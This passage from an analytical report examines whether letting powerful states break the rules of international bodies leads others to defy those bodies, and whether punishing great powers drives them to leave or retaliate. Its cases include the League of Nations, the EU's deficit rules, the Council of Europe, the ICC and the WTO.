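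But a two-year limit is very generous for a UN that needs cash. In June 2026 the Assembly changed its financial rules to ease the shortage, as the Congressional Research Service's *The United States and United Nations Reform* notes. Chen told PassBlue, for *We've Prevented a Crash, Says UN Controller About the Organization's Cash Woes* (2026), that this did not solve the underlying problem, which he traced mainly to the United States withholding money and China paying late. Russia, whose Soviet predecessor was itself a debtor in 1964, now complains too. Alexander Alimov, a Russian deputy foreign minister, said in November that the American debt "certainly has an impact" on the UN's work, according to Sputnik's *US Debt to UN Affects Organization's Activity* (2026).

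Nobody knows whether the Assembly would take away the American vote if the country's arrears reached the limit. UN officials now treat the loss as automatic, as the United States did in 1964. When reporters asked about the United States in January 2026, the UN spokesman said the Secretary-General had no decision to make because the rule was in the Charter. Chen expects the United States to reach the limit in 2027 or 2028 but remain a member, since it would keep its seat and veto in the Security Council. He thinks its absence from Assembly votes might encourage the other members to do more there.

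## Whether unpunished defiance leads other members to disobey

Most UN members kept paying their dues after the Soviet Union and France avoided losing their General Assembly votes under Article 19. People who believe that unpunished defiance spreads usually cite the League of Nations, which failed to stop Japan in Manchuria and then Italy in Abyssinia, but this sequence doesn't show that the first failure caused the second. The European Union's limit on government deficits offers a better test, because researchers can compare how much other members borrowed before and after France and Germany escaped a penalty.

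### Manchuria, 1931 to 1933

On 18 September 1931, Japanese officers guarding a railway in Manchuria, in north-eastern China, blew up a short stretch of track, blamed Chinese soldiers and began to conquer the region. China appealed to the League of Nations. Article 16 of the League's Covenant required members to cut off trade and finance with any member that went to war in breach of its promises. But neither side had declared war, so governments that wanted to keep trading with Japan could say the article did not apply.

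The League sent five investigators under the Earl of Lytton, a British politician. By the time they reported, in October 1932, Japan had set up a puppet state called Manchukuo. The Lytton report rejected Japan's claim of self-defence and recommended self-government for Manchuria under Chinese sovereignty. In February 1933 the League's Assembly condemned the occupation by 42 votes to 1, with Japan against, Siam abstaining and 13 members absent. Japan's delegates walked out, and their government soon announced that it would leave the League.

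The Assembly imposed no sanctions but asked members not to recognise Manchukuo. Most complied for years, though few gave up anything by doing so. El Salvador, which had missed the vote, recognised Manchukuo in 1934, but Italy and Germany waited until 1937 and 1938, when they had become Japan's partners.

### Abyssinia, 1935 to 1936

Obeying the Covenant became harder when Italy invaded Abyssinia, now Ethiopia, on 3 October 1935, because sanctions would reduce members' own trade. Even so, 50 states agreed within days to punish Italy. Only Italy voted against, while Austria, Hungary and Albania declined to take part. If governments had learned from Manchuria that they could ignore the Covenant, one would expect them to have ignored it then.

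The sanctions began on 18 November. League members stopped selling arms to Italy, lending it money and buying its goods, and they banned exports of some materials, including rubber, tin and aluminium. They went on selling it oil, coal, iron and steel. The official reason was that members did not control enough of the world's supply of these goods. The United States, which had never joined the League, was the largest oil producer, and its companies could have sold Italy whatever the members withheld.

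Britain and France had other reasons to leave oil out of the sanctions. The Italian dictator, Benito Mussolini, let them know he would treat an oil embargo as an act of war. British admirals did not want to lose ships in the Mediterranean that they might need against Japan, and Pierre Laval, the French prime minister, wanted Italy's help against Germany. Britain also kept the Suez Canal open to Italian troopships.

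In early December the British cabinet decided to support an oil embargo, but to try for a settlement first. Samuel Hoare, the foreign secretary, went to Paris and agreed with Laval on a plan that would have given Italy a large part of Abyssinia and economic control over much of the rest. In return, Abyssinia would have received an outlet to the sea. French newspapers printed the terms within days. The plan caused such anger in Britain that Hoare had to resign, and Laval's government fell in January. Nobody carried out the plan, but efforts to impose an oil embargo never recovered.

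In February 1936 the League's experts reported that an oil embargo could work within about three and a half months if the United States held its sales to their earlier level. Members were still discussing the embargo when Italian troops entered the Abyssinian capital on 5 May. Haile Selassie, the exiled emperor, told the Assembly on 30 June that the value of the promises made to small states was at stake. The members lifted the sanctions two weeks later.

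### What governments learned from the League

In December 1934, almost two years after the vote on Manchuria, Mussolini ordered his generals to prepare for the conquest of Abyssinia. He may well have noticed that Japan had gone unpunished. But he also got much better evidence about Britain and France, the two governments that could stop him. Laval indicated to him in January 1935 that France would not oppose him, and in April the leaders of Britain, France and Italy met at Stresa to coordinate against Germany and left Abyssinia off the agenda.

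In March 1936, while the League was still arguing about an oil embargo on Italy, Adolf Hitler sent troops into the Rhineland, which Germany had promised to keep demilitarised. This is the strongest case for the view that unpunished defiance leads others to disobey. Yet Hitler had taken Germany out of the League in 1933 and had wanted to overturn the peace settlement long before Italy defied the League. The sanctions also helped him in a way unrelated to the League's reputation, by turning Italy against Britain and France. Early in 1936, Mussolini told the German ambassador that Italy would not join them in acting against Germany.

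Historians still disagree about how much these episodes mattered. Many think the League ceased to be a serious political force after Abyssinia. Manchuria's importance is more doubtful, and the British historian A. J. P. Taylor thought that people made it into a turning point only afterwards. Historians also disagree about what Britain and France should have done about Italy. Some think an oil embargo would have beaten Mussolini and deterred Hitler, while others think leaving Mussolini alone would have kept him on the side of Britain and France. Either course might have been better than the sanctions they imposed, which offended Italy but were too weak to stop it.

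The small states stopped accepting the duty to punish invaders but did not plan invasions of their own, so the lesson they drew was different from the one the credibility argument predicts. On 1 July 1936, Denmark, Finland, the Netherlands, Norway, Spain, Sweden and Switzerland declared that they could not consider themselves fully bound by Article 16 while members applied the Covenant so incompletely. In 1938 the League's Council released Switzerland from the duty to punish altogether.

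A small calculation shows why. Suppose that sanctions cost a government 4 units of trade and that it values stopping the aggressor at 10. If it gives the sanctions a 60% chance of success, it expects to gain 6 and joins in. If the large members then leave out oil and the chance drops to 30%, it expects to gain only 3 and would rather keep its trade. The government is no less afraid of punishment than before. It has stopped obeying because its own effort is worth less when others hold back. (A government may also be tempted to let others do the work, which makes cooperation harder still.)

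The League's members still obeyed a costly rule after Japan went unpunished, but many gave it up after they tried to punish Italy and failed. Their own wasted sacrifice probably influenced them more than seeing a great power get away with a breach.

### The euro's deficit rules, 2002 to 2005

The Stability and Growth Pact, which EU governments agreed in 1997, limits a country's yearly deficit to 3% of its economic output. It is meant to stop one government's heavy borrowing from harming the others that share the euro. The European Commission, the EU's executive, monitors the figures and recommends action. The finance ministers, meeting as the Council, decide whether to act and can eventually fine a euro country that does not correct its deficit.

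*The European Court of Justice and the Stability and Growth Pact* dates the first formal step against Germany to November 2002 and the first against France to April 2003. The Council found that both countries had excessive deficits and set deadlines for correcting them. When the deadlines passed, the Commission recommended that the Council declare both countries' measures inadequate and give the two governments formal notice to do more. This would have brought them close to sanctions.

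Germany's chancellor, Gerhard Schröder, later said that his government was already under pressure over its economic reforms. It would have had to cut 20 billion euros to get below the limit, which it thought was too much. Knowledge at Wharton reported at the time that France and Germany were also counting on Italy and Portugal, which had large deficits of their own, to help them block action. A country could not vote on its own case but could vote on another's. A formal notice to Germany needed 40 of the 60 weighted votes held by the other eleven euro countries. France and Italy had 10 each, so they needed only one more country to block it.

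On 25 November 2003 the Council lacked the majority it needed to approve the Commission's recommendations. It then adopted conclusions that put both cases on hold and gave the two countries new recommendations based on their own promises. European Sources Online describes widespread criticism, including of how the EU governed itself.

The Commission sued the Council. On 13 July 2004 the European Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, ruled partly for each side (*Judgment of the Court of Justice in Case C-27/04*, 2004). The Court would not overturn the failed vote, because a vote without a majority produces no decision to overturn. But it annulled the Council's conclusions. The EU's regulation allowed the Council to suspend a case only in listed circumstances, which did not include unilateral promises by the accused country. The Council also could not change its earlier recommendations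 without a proposal from the Commission.

The finance ministers could therefore still spare a country by failing to agree on the next step, but they could not offer it easier terms on their own initiative. The day after the ruling, the Commission decided to make no new recommendations on France and Germany until the autumn (King, 2004, *Commission go-slow over budget deficits*), and neither country ever paid a fine.

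The governments then changed the rules, and from 2005 they put more weight on a country's deficit after adjusting for the state of its economy, since tax revenues fall in a slump even if a government changes nothing. There was a good economic case for this, because a rigid limit can force a country to cut spending during a recession. But the offenders also wanted self-serving changes. Germany wanted to exclude its payments to the EU from the calculation, and France wanted to exclude military spending.

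### What the other euro countries did next

In *Deficit Policy within the Framework of the Stability and Growth Pact*, Afflatet (2017) tested the common claim that the 2003 decision led other countries to borrow more. He compared budgets from 1995 to 2015, allowing for growth, unemployment, elections and the kind of government. He found no evidence of higher deficits after 2003, either among the twelve countries that had joined the euro by 2001 or in the EU as a whole.

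His test covers twelve countries, including France and Germany, whose own deficits fell after 2003. That fall could hide a rise in the other countries' deficits. The table separates France and Germany from the other ten, using the budget figures that Afflatet reports, with deficits shown as negative numbers.

| Year | Germany (% of output) | France (% of output) | Others with deficits above 3% | Average balance of the other ten (% of output) |
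|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2001 | −3.1 | −1.5 | 3 | −0.1 |
| 2002 | −3.8 | −3.1 | 3 | −0.9 |
| 2003 | −4.2 | −4.1 | 4 | −1.4 |
| 2004 | −3.8 | −3.6 | 4 | −1.9 |
| 2005 | −3.3 | −2.9 | 3 | −1.5 |
| 2006 | −1.6 | −2.3 | 3 | −0.3 |
| 2007 | 0.2 | −2.7 | 2 | −0.1 |

The other ten countries broke the limit ten times in the three years to 2003 and ten times in the next three. Greece, Italy and Portugal account for 20 of the 22 breaches in the table. The Netherlands went slightly over the limit in 2003 but cut its deficit to 1.7% in 2004 and 0.3% in 2005, even though two larger neighbours had just gone unpunished.

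Counting the countries that broke the limit is a crude measure, because a country already over it can run a larger deficit without changing the count. The average deficit of Greece, Italy and Portugal rose from 4.1% in 2001–2003 to 5.0% in 2004–2006, while the average surplus of the other seven slipped from 0.6% to 0.4%. If the decision encouraged anyone, it was probably the countries already breaking the rule. But those three had other troubles, including slow growth in Italy and Portugal, so the figures are not proof that the decision caused their deficits to grow.

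Later changes in compliance also fit the economic cycle better than a collapse of discipline after 2003. Larch and Santacroce (2020), in *Numerical compliance with EU fiscal rules*, checked whether each country stayed within the main limits, ignoring the many legal exceptions. Among the same twelve euro countries, compliance with the deficit limit was 73% in 1998–2007, fell to 31% in 2008–2011 during the financial crisis and recovered to 72% in 2012–2019. In 2007, four years after France and Germany escaped punishment, more than 80% of EU members met both the deficit and the debt rules.

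Larch and Santacroce point out that this recovery was partly due to the boom, because booms increase tax revenue and make deficits look small. Far fewer countries met the stricter tests that allow for a boom in the years before 2008. Some governments may therefore have relaxed their fiscal discipline after 2003 while keeping their deficits within the 3% limit. Larch and Santacroce's averages do not show whether this happened, because they do not separate the years before the Council's decision from the years between it and 2008.

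Afflatet thinks the decision made little difference because governments had never expected much from the Pact. He cites research on how countries used accounting devices to keep borrowing out of their official deficits, and an argument that ministers avoid punishing each other because they may need the same favour later. If he is right, the EU had little credibility to lose by sparing France and Germany.

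Others think the Pact did restrain borrowing. Koehler and König (2014), in *Fiscal Governance in the Eurozone*, used rich countries outside the euro to estimate how much the euro countries would have owed without the common currency and its rules. They found that the euro countries' total debt was lower than this estimate, mainly because of the richer countries of central and northern Europe, but that Greece, Portugal and Italy owed more. Low interest rates under the euro had also made borrowing cheaper for these three. The comparison begins in 1999, so it cannot isolate the effect of the 2003 decision.

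The clearest damage was to the rules and their enforcement. In 2016 the Council found that Spain and Portugal had not done enough about their deficits, and then set their fines at zero. After sparing Germany and France, it would have had trouble defending a fine for Portugal. Members also made the debt rule easier for the most indebted countries. Under the old test, a country with debt of 140% of its output had to reduce it by about 4 percentage points a year at first. Since 2025, according to the European Fiscal Board's *Compliance Tracker*, a fall of 1 point has been enough to comply. Fairness and economic sense can both explain these choices, but the choices also bring the shallow compliance that Downs and his colleagues warned about.

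### Research on reputations for resolve

Political scientists have studied a similar question about states. During the Cold War, the American economist Thomas Schelling argued that a country that backed down in one place would face challenges elsewhere. Researchers disagree about whether other governments use a country's past behaviour to judge its resolve, meaning its willingness to risk war for its aims.

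The sceptics relied mostly on case studies. Ted Hopf found that when the United States was weak in less important regions, Soviet leaders did not conclude that it would also be weak in Europe or East Asia. Jonathan Mercer argued from psychology that a government usually attributes an opponent's retreat to circumstances, and so does not expect the opponent to retreat next time. Daryl Press studied European politics in the 1930s and the Cold War. He found no evidence that Nazi leaders predicted their opponents' behaviour from earlier retreats. In his view, governments look at an opponent's military power and what the opponent has at stake.

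Press's finding counts against the usual story about Hitler and the League. But *Revisiting Reputation* (Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo 2015) argues that the sceptics looked for evidence at the wrong time. Before Argentina invaded the Falkland Islands in 1982, its foreign minister noted that Britain had backed down over Suez and Rhodesia, and concluded that Britain would not fight. Once the crisis began, Argentine officials said only that Britain did not care enough about the islands. A researcher who read only papers from the crisis would miss the earlier reasoning, because it had already shaped what Argentina thought Britain had at stake.

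Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo therefore examined which countries became targets in the first place. They used a list of 2,332 military incidents between states from 1816 to 2001, including threats and border violations as well as wars. For each pair of countries, they checked whether one had started a dispute with the other in each year. They scored a country as having a bad reputation if it had given in without using force, and reduced that score by a tenth each year until it reached zero after a decade. They controlled for military strength, distance, alliances, democracy and how many disputes the target had recently been in.

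| Comparison | Result |
|---|---|
| Gave in last year, against no such retreat in ten years | More than twice as likely to face a challenge |
| The same, leaving out the state it had given in to | About 60% more likely |
| Gave in over territory, then faced a new challenge over territory | More than 15 times as likely |
| Gave in over something else, then faced a challenge over territory | A much smaller rise, which could be chance |
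| The leader who gave in had since left office | No measurable difference |
| No military victory in ten years, against a victory last year | 50% more likely to face a challenge |

The second row is the most useful here because it shows how governments behaved after watching a retreat in a dispute that was not theirs. They seem to have drawn a lesson, but a weaker one than the state that had won the concession did. The next two rows suggest that they mainly applied lessons to similar disputes. The figures are relative, and most pairs of countries have no dispute in a given year, so even a doubled risk is usually small.

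Countries that give in may differ from others in ways the statistics don't account for. A government in political trouble at home, for example, might both retreat and attract new challengers. Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo got a similar result when they compared each pair of countries only with itself over time, which removes lasting differences between pairs but not temporary ones. A critic replied in War on the Rocks that a state's record probably influences its adversaries, but denied that the United States must intervene in one country to coerce another. The two sides disagree less than they appear to, since Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo also reject Schelling's strongest claims. *Domestic Sources of International Reputation* reports that scholars increasingly agree that both states and leaders have reputations.

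### From a state's reputation to an organisation's

None of this research measures what governments think of an organisation after it spares a member. In the closest parallel, the League counts as the party that gave in to Japan, and Italy as an observer deciding whether to challenge the League. But the main results do not separate backing down to strong opponents from backing down to weak ones, so they do not show how much a small state learns when an organisation gives in to a large one.

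An organisation's resolve also depends on its members. To judge what would happen if he invaded Ethiopia, Mussolini looked to Britain and France. In August 1939 Hitler told his generals that their enemies were "small worms" and that he had seen them at Munich, where Britain and France had agreed to let him take part of Czechoslovakia. This is good evidence that he drew conclusions from a retreat, but they were about the leaders of two countries, and the League had no part in the Munich agreement.

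The finding about departed leaders may apply better to international organisations. If a state's reputation survives a change of government, an organisation's could survive a new secretary-general. Its reputation should change more when the states that decide its cases change sides. For example, a government that saw EU ministers spare France and Germany would want to know whether those ministers had a reason to spare it too.

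### Which members are likely to follow

Italy and Portugal had good reason to see the 2003 decision as a sign of how they might be treated, because they had the same problem as France and Germany, which needed their votes. The Netherlands had no such bargain to rely on. Afflatet cites a related argument that small countries have more reason to obey because they suffer more from a loss of reputation than large ones. A defier's example should therefore matter most to members that could use the same excuse and turn to the same countries for protection, whatever their size.

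For defiance to spread, other members must also know what happened. The finance ministers' vote made news across Europe, and Japan's delegates walked out of the Assembly in front of the other members. A government that hides its deficit sets no example until it is found out. But hiding its leniency would help an organisation only for a while, and members that found out later might trust its other reports less.

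The most important factor in these cases is whether a rule depends on reciprocity. The Netherlands could benefit from borrowing less even if Germany borrowed more, because it would have less debt to repay. Norway gained almost nothing from sanctions unless larger countries joined in. When a rule depends on reciprocity, as sanctions do, other members may stop obeying even if they are certain they would be punished, and an organisation cannot win them back merely by being stricter with the next small offender.

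## Whether powerful members leave or retaliate when rules are enforced on them

Defenders of leniency predict that a great power will leave a body that punishes it, and past cases can test this. Their argument also depends on a less often stated claim that a great power will stay and cooperate if the body treats it gently. A power can also retaliate without leaving, by stopping its payments, blocking the body's work from inside, or imposing sanctions on the body's officials.

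### How often states leave

For *Why do Countries Walk Away from International Organizations?* (2026), the political scientists von Borzyskowski and Vabulas searched news archives and found 488 cases since 1914 in which a state withdrew from an international organisation or was suspended by it. About 80% were withdrawals, with 387 between 1914 and 2022, or three to four a year worldwide. Withdrawals have not become more common, although there are now many more organisations to leave.

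Some political scientists have found that a state is more likely to leave when its preferred policies have moved away from those of the other members and its power is declining. A declining state has reason to bargain hard now because it will have less leverage later. Nationalist and populist governments were not consistently more likely to leave, and states were not more likely to leave organisations with tough enforcement. Other political scientists disagree on this last point, arguing that an organisation's authority has always influenced decisions to leave.

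The result on enforcement is encouraging for those who favour punishing great powers, but it concerns organisations that can punish members and may seldom have done so. Governments that expect to break a rule may also stay out of any body that would punish them for it, as the United States has stayed out of the International Criminal Court. The members of such a body would then mostly be states with little to fear from it, so few would leave.

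Even in the League of Nations, the evidence that penalties drive powerful members out is mixed. Japan left after a verdict that carried no sanctions, while Italy stayed through eight months of sanctions and left in December 1937, seventeen months after they ended.

Governments threaten to leave international bodies much more often than they leave, and by some counts they carry out about 10% of their threats. The risk to a threatened body is higher than that, because a government may stay after winning concessions. In 2018 President Donald Trump threatened to leave NATO, the Western military alliance, and the Universal Postal Union, which sets the terms on which countries deliver each other's mail. NATO members sped up their planned increases in military spending, and the postal union agreed to lower American costs. Both count as threats not carried out because the United States stayed, even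 though it got much of what it wanted.

Suppose governments threaten to leave 100 times and carry out 10 of those threats. If organisations gave way in 30 of the other cases, and those 30 states would otherwise have left, an organisation that stands firm has a 40% risk of losing the member. Nobody knows how many such cases there really are.

Leaving also harms the state that leaves. According to von Borzyskowski and Vabulas (2025), in *Exit from International Organizations*, firms that rate political risk tend to downgrade it, other states sign fewer treaties with it, and it is less likely to win an elected seat on the UN Security Council. The last of these doesn't affect the Council's five permanent members, which don't stand for election.

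### Russia and the Council of Europe

Russia's dispute with the Council of Europe comes closest to a direct test, because the Council punished Russia, relented, and later expelled it. The Council, which is separate from the European Union and had 47 members at the time, runs the European Court of Human Rights. Governments are represented in its Committee of Ministers, and members of national parliaments sit in its Parliamentary Assembly (PACE).

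On 10 April 2014, three weeks after Russia annexed Crimea from Ukraine, the Parliamentary Assembly of the Council of Europe (PACE) took away the Russian delegation's votes, its places on the Assembly's leading committees and its right to observe elections. It let the delegation stay because, according to PACE's *Reconsideration on substantive grounds of the previously ratified credentials* (2014), members wanted to keep confronting Russia "face-to-face" with questions. The Assembly also threatened to annul the delegation's credentials if Russia did not reverse the annexation.

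The Russians prevented those confrontations by staying away. Their delegation stopped taking part in the Assembly in 2016, and in 2017 Russia stopped paying its dues of €33 million a year, according to the Warsaw research centre OSW (2019). Those dues were about 7% of the Council of Europe's budget. Russia said it would pay again when the Assembly lifted the penalty. In April 2019 it announced that it would leave the Council if its delegates could not help elect the next secretary-general, according to PISM's *Russia's Return to the Parliamentary Assembly of the Council of Europe*.

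The Assembly gave way that June, voting 118 to 62, with 10 abstentions, to change its rules so that a challenge to a delegation's credentials could no longer lead to the delegation losing its votes. Euronews' *Council of Europe backs restoring Russian voting rights* (2019) quotes the head of Ukraine's delegation as saying the decision sent a "very bad message". Two days later the Assembly confirmed the Russians' return by 116 to 62, and seven delegations, including those of Ukraine, Poland and the Baltic states, walked out in protest.

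In return, PACE's *Challenge, on substantive grounds, of the still unratified credentials* (2019) called on Russia to pay its debts, release 24 captured Ukrainian sailors and cooperate with investigators over the Malaysian airliner that Russian-backed forces had shot down in 2014. Russia soon resumed its payments but kept Crimea, whose annexation had led to the penalty.

The new rule protected every delegation, so the Assembly treated Russia as it would treat a small state, but only by giving up its power to punish either. However, it began work on a joint procedure with the governments for responding to serious violations. The European Stability Initiative, in *Why Russia had to be expelled from the Council of Europe*, thinks Russia had bet that Germany, France and others cared more about Russia's membership and money than Russia did.

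Russia launched its full-scale invasion of Ukraine on 24 February 2022, and the Council of Europe's Committee of Ministers suspended Russia the next day. On 15 March the Council's Parliamentary Assembly unanimously advised that Russia could no longer be a member. Russia gave notice of withdrawal the same day, but the Committee ended its membership on 16 March without waiting for the notice period to end, as the Council's *Resolution CM/Res(2022)2 on the cessation of the membership of the Russian Federation* (2022) records. This exit could reasonably count as either a withdrawal or an expulsion.

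Replacing Russia's money was fairly easy. Schou (2023), in *Budgets and priorities of the Council of Europe for the period 2024-2027*, puts the gap in that year's budget at €27.4 million, which the remaining 46 members covered at an average of about €600,000 each. The members might have been less willing to pay in 2019, when they disagreed about Russia and there was no full-scale invasion to unite them. Still, they could have afforded to resist the financial threat that helped Russia regain its voting rights.

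Russians with complaints against their own government lost much more. In 2016 the European Court of Human Rights found a violation in 222 of its 228 judgments in Russian cases. Russia stopped being bound by the human rights convention on 16 September 2022. The Court can still hear complaints about earlier events, and 17,450 applications against Russia were pending at that point, according to the Irish legal rights group FLAC. The best argument for the 2019 retreat is that it kept the Court open to Russians for about three more years, though Russia was already ignoring many of its judgments.

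Many parliamentarians came to regret letting Russia back. Agence Europe reported that they apologised to their Ukrainian and eastern European colleagues during the debate on Russia's expulsion for not listening to them. But there is little reason to think that keeping the Russian delegation out would have prevented the invasion. Neither losing its votes for five years nor regaining them visibly affected Russian policy in Ukraine.

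### Why Russia stayed in the United Nations

On 25 February 2022, Russia vetoed a UN Security Council draft resolution on its invasion of Ukraine. On 2 March, the General Assembly demanded that Russia withdraw, by 141 votes to 5 with 35 abstentions. The demand was a non-binding recommendation, and Russia ignored it.

On 7 April the Assembly went further and suspended Russia from the Human Rights Council, a 47-member body that the Assembly elects. The vote was 93 to 24, with 58 abstentions, which met the two-thirds requirement because abstentions do not count. Russia responded by giving up its seat. It ran for the council again in October 2023 and lost with 83 votes, which suggests that it had valued the seat more than its resignation implied.

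The Council of the Baltic Sea States and the UN's tourism organisation also moved to suspend Russia after the invasion, and Russia left both. It stayed in the UN, most likely because leaving would have meant giving up its veto, its best protection against UN sanctions. The chance that a member leaves therefore depends partly on what the body gives it. A body can probably impose a mild penalty on a powerful member without driving it out if membership provides something the member cannot get elsewhere.

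Condemnation of Russia also became harder to sustain because the United States, one of its strongest critics, changed sides after an election. In February 2023 the Assembly again called for Russia to withdraw from Ukraine, with 141 votes in favour. Two years later a Ukrainian and European text won only 93, with 18 against and 65 abstentions, and the United States voted against it alongside Russia. Russia had not needed to threaten to leave the UN to win back other members.

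### The criminal court and American sanctions

The International Criminal Court, which tries individuals for genocide, war crimes and other grave crimes, has provoked a much harsher reaction. The United States, Russia and Israel are not among its 125 member states, but the court can still try their nationals for crimes committed on a member's territory. Its judges issued a warrant for Vladimir Putin, the Russian president, in March 2023 over the deportation of Ukrainian children. In November 2024 they issued warrants for Benjamin Netanyahu, the Israeli prime minister, and Yoav Gallant, his former defence minister, over the war in Gaza.

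Members of the International Criminal Court must arrest anyone on their territory who is wanted by the court. Mongolia welcomed Putin in September 2024 without arresting him. Hungary did the same for Netanyahu in April 2025 and announced during his visit that it would leave the court. The judges found that both countries had broken this obligation and reported them to the other members, who imposed no penalty. The warrants have had some effect on travel, since Putin stayed away from a 2023 summit in South Africa after months of argument over whether the government would have to arrest him.

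Russia put the court's prosecutor on a wanted list. The United States could do the court more harm, because banks and technology companies around the world depend on access to the American market. It had sanctioned the previous prosecutor in 2020, after judges allowed an investigation that included American personnel in Afghanistan. President Joe Biden lifted those sanctions, and in 2023 his government gave the court evidence of Russian crimes in Ukraine. Trump authorised new sanctions in February 2025, soon after returning to office.

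In December 2025 the American secretary of state, Marco Rubio, sanctioned two International Criminal Court judges, citing their vote to reject an Israeli appeal (Common Dreams, *ICC Slams New US Sanctions on Judges as 'Flagrant Attack'*, 2025). By August 2026 the sanctions covered nine of the court's 18 judges. One of them, Kimberly Prost of Canada, told the Associated Press that she had lost the use of her credit cards (*ICC slams US decision to sanction the court's president*, 2026).

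On 9 October the United States sanctioned the International Criminal Court (ICC) as an institution. Rubio said, "Either the ICC will end its threats, or we will end the ICC" (JNS, *US Sanctions Entire International Criminal Court in The Hague*, 2026). The US government issued licences that let companies keep dealing with the court until 7 April 2027, and offered to negotiate in the meantime. It wants the court to try only the nationals of member states, which would protect Putin and Netanyahu as well as Americans.

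Here the link between enforcement and retaliation is hard to dispute, because Rubio named the rulings he objected to and sanctioned the judges who made them. But the case gives only limited support to leniency. The court has closed its investigation of American personnel in Afghanistan, as Outlook India's *US Imposes Sanctions On ICC* (2026) notes, and the United States later sanctioned the whole court anyway. The American government was asking for permanent immunity, which closing one case did not provide.

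The court's members are divided over how much to concede. Canada, Japan, Britain and five other governments issued a joint statement supporting the court. But diplomats told Reuters that members could "clarify" when the court may prosecute serving leaders of non-member states, according to *International Criminal Court meets under cloud of US sanctions* (2026). One diplomat mentioned exempting troops on international missions. Human Rights Watch warned in *ICC* (2026) that such offers would guarantee impunity for certain powerful people and severely damage the court's legitimacy.

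A formal amendment could not meet the American deadline. Two thirds of the members would have to approve it before governments began ratifying it, and Infokava's *ICC under US sanctions* (2026) cites an estimate that the vote could come in December 2027 at the earliest, eight months after the licences expire.

Some members have decided to leave instead. The court's president, Tomoko Akane, said in November that six states had given notice of withdrawal in the year covered by her annual report, and that a seventh had since taken steps to do so. The United States has openly urged members to withdraw, and diplomats say Russia is lobbying them to do the same. American pressure cannot explain all the departures, because Burkina Faso, Mali and Niger announced theirs in September 2025, ten months before Rubio launched his campaign to dismantle the court.

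### Blocking the trade judges

The United States has done more lasting damage to the World Trade Organization without leaving it. The WTO's Appellate Body should have seven members, three of whom decide each case. Governments in the WTO appoint its members by consensus, so any one government can block every appointment.

The United States first blocked a single judge on the WTO's Appellate Body. In 2016 the Obama administration refused a second term to Seung Wha Chang of South Korea because it objected to rulings he had taken part in. The Trump administration blocked all appointments from 2017, and the Biden administration continued to do so. By early 2025 about 130 members supported a proposal to start filling the seats, but the United States had rejected it more than eighty times.

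American officials complained that the judges missed their 90-day deadline, treated their own past decisions as binding and created obligations that governments had never accepted. They especially disliked rulings against the method the United States used to calculate duties on goods sold below their normal price. The United States had lost a series of cases on that method, so enforcement was at least part of the reason for the break. But it had also lost the steel case in 2003 and complied without attacking the court. Its frustration seems to have grown over many years of rulings, so it is hard to name a single penalty that caused the break.

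For the United States, blocking the appointment of judges to the World Trade Organization's appeals body was in some ways better than leaving the organization. It kept its rights as a member and could avoid the effects of a lost case by appealing to a body with no judges. Other members could do the same, though the United States had no particular wish to free them from the rules. Indonesia did so in December 2022, after the European Union won a case against its ban on exporting nickel ore.

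The European Union, China and some other members agreed in 2020 to send appeals among themselves to arbitrators. Their arrangement does not need American consent, but it cannot bind the United States or any other member that has not joined.

### Departures that no penalty explains

On 7 January 2026 Trump ordered the United States to withdraw from 66 international bodies, including 31 connected with the UN. JURIST's *Trump orders US withdrawal from 66 international organizations, including UN climate bodies* (2026) quotes an official complaint about "radical climate policies, global governance, and ideological programs". If powers leave mainly because bodies punish them, one would expect many of these withdrawals to have followed penalties.

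The United States belongs to about 90 formal intergovernmental organisations, and von Borzyskowski and Vabulas found only a handful of them on the list. They name four, which deal with tropical timber, lead and zinc, the preservation of cultural property, and development in Asia. None of the four had punished the United States. Many of the other entries are coalitions, funds or programmes, and a few, such as the UN University, have no member states. Trump did not leave the UN or the World Bank, where the United States has the largest share of the votes.

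The American exit from UNESCO, the UN's education and culture agency, is the closest thing to an exception. UNESCO admitted Palestine as a member in 2011, and American law then required the United States to stop paying its dues. After two years, UNESCO took away the American vote under its rule on arrears. In 2017 the United States announced that it would leave, citing its mounting debt, the need for reform, and what it called an anti-Israel bias. The loss of its vote may therefore have contributed to the exit, but the dispute had begun before that penalty.

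The other American departures from UNESCO did not follow a penalty. Ronald Reagan's government announced a withdrawal in 1983. The United States rejoined in 2003 and again in 2023, the second time partly to keep China from setting standards in its absence. In 2025 Donald Trump announced another withdrawal, which takes effect on 31 December 2026.

These cases are strong evidence against the claim that leniency keeps a great power from leaving an international body. Most of the bodies the United States left had never punished it. It left because it disliked their purpose or saw little use in them.

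But these exits do not prove that penalties are harmless, because international bodies so rarely punish the United States. Suppose two of the 90 organisations it belongs to punish it, and it leaves one of those two and eight of the other 88. Eight of the nine exits would follow no penalty, yet the United States would have left half of the organisations that punished it and only 9% of the rest. With so few penalties to study, nobody can estimate the real difference with much confidence.

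### What other members can repair

The four forms of retaliation do different kinds of damage, and the other members can repair some of it much more easily than the rest.

| What the power does | What the body loses | What the other members can do |
|---|---|---|
| Leaves | Dues, expertise and any legal hold over that state | Pay more, and let it return |
| Stops paying | Cash, while the debtor keeps its seat | Share the cost, or suspend the debtor if the rules allow |
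| Blocks from inside | A function that every member uses | Build a substitute among those willing to join |
| Sanctions officials | Banks, suppliers and perhaps staff | Find providers that do not depend on that power |

About half of the states that withdraw from an international organisation later return. The Netherlands, for example, left the International Whaling Commission in 1959, returned in 1962, left again in 1970 and returned in 1977. A withdrawal also does not usually destroy the organisation. In *When do member state withdrawals lead to the death of international organizations?*, von Borzyskowski and Vabulas (2024) doubted that there was a general link between withdrawals and an organisation's death, but found that the risk rises when founding members leave.

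When a powerful member leaves, others may follow. After Britain left the UN's industrial development agency in 2012, eight more states, including France, left over the next five years. But the remaining members may find it easier to agree. The World Health Organization adopted a pandemic treaty in May 2025, after the United States had stopped taking part in the talks, and von Borzyskowski and Vabulas think agreement might have been impossible if the Americans had stayed. Without the United States, the treaty will cover fewer countries, and the organisation has lost its largest donor.

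Obstruction is harder to fix than missing dues, because the obstructing member still has a right to take part in the decision to stop it. WTO members, for example, make nearly all their decisions by consensus, and they would have to abandon that practice to appoint appeal judges over an American objection.

Sanctions can hurt even a body that has plenty of money and united members. Japan, the criminal court's largest contributor, paid its dues early, and the court paid its staff part of their 2026 salaries in advance. The court has also replaced Microsoft's software with open-source programs, but it still needs a bank willing to defy the American government. One proposal is for the European Central Bank to hold the court's funds. Diplomats hope for a solution by mid-February, about seven weeks before the licences run out.

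## When powerful states have given way

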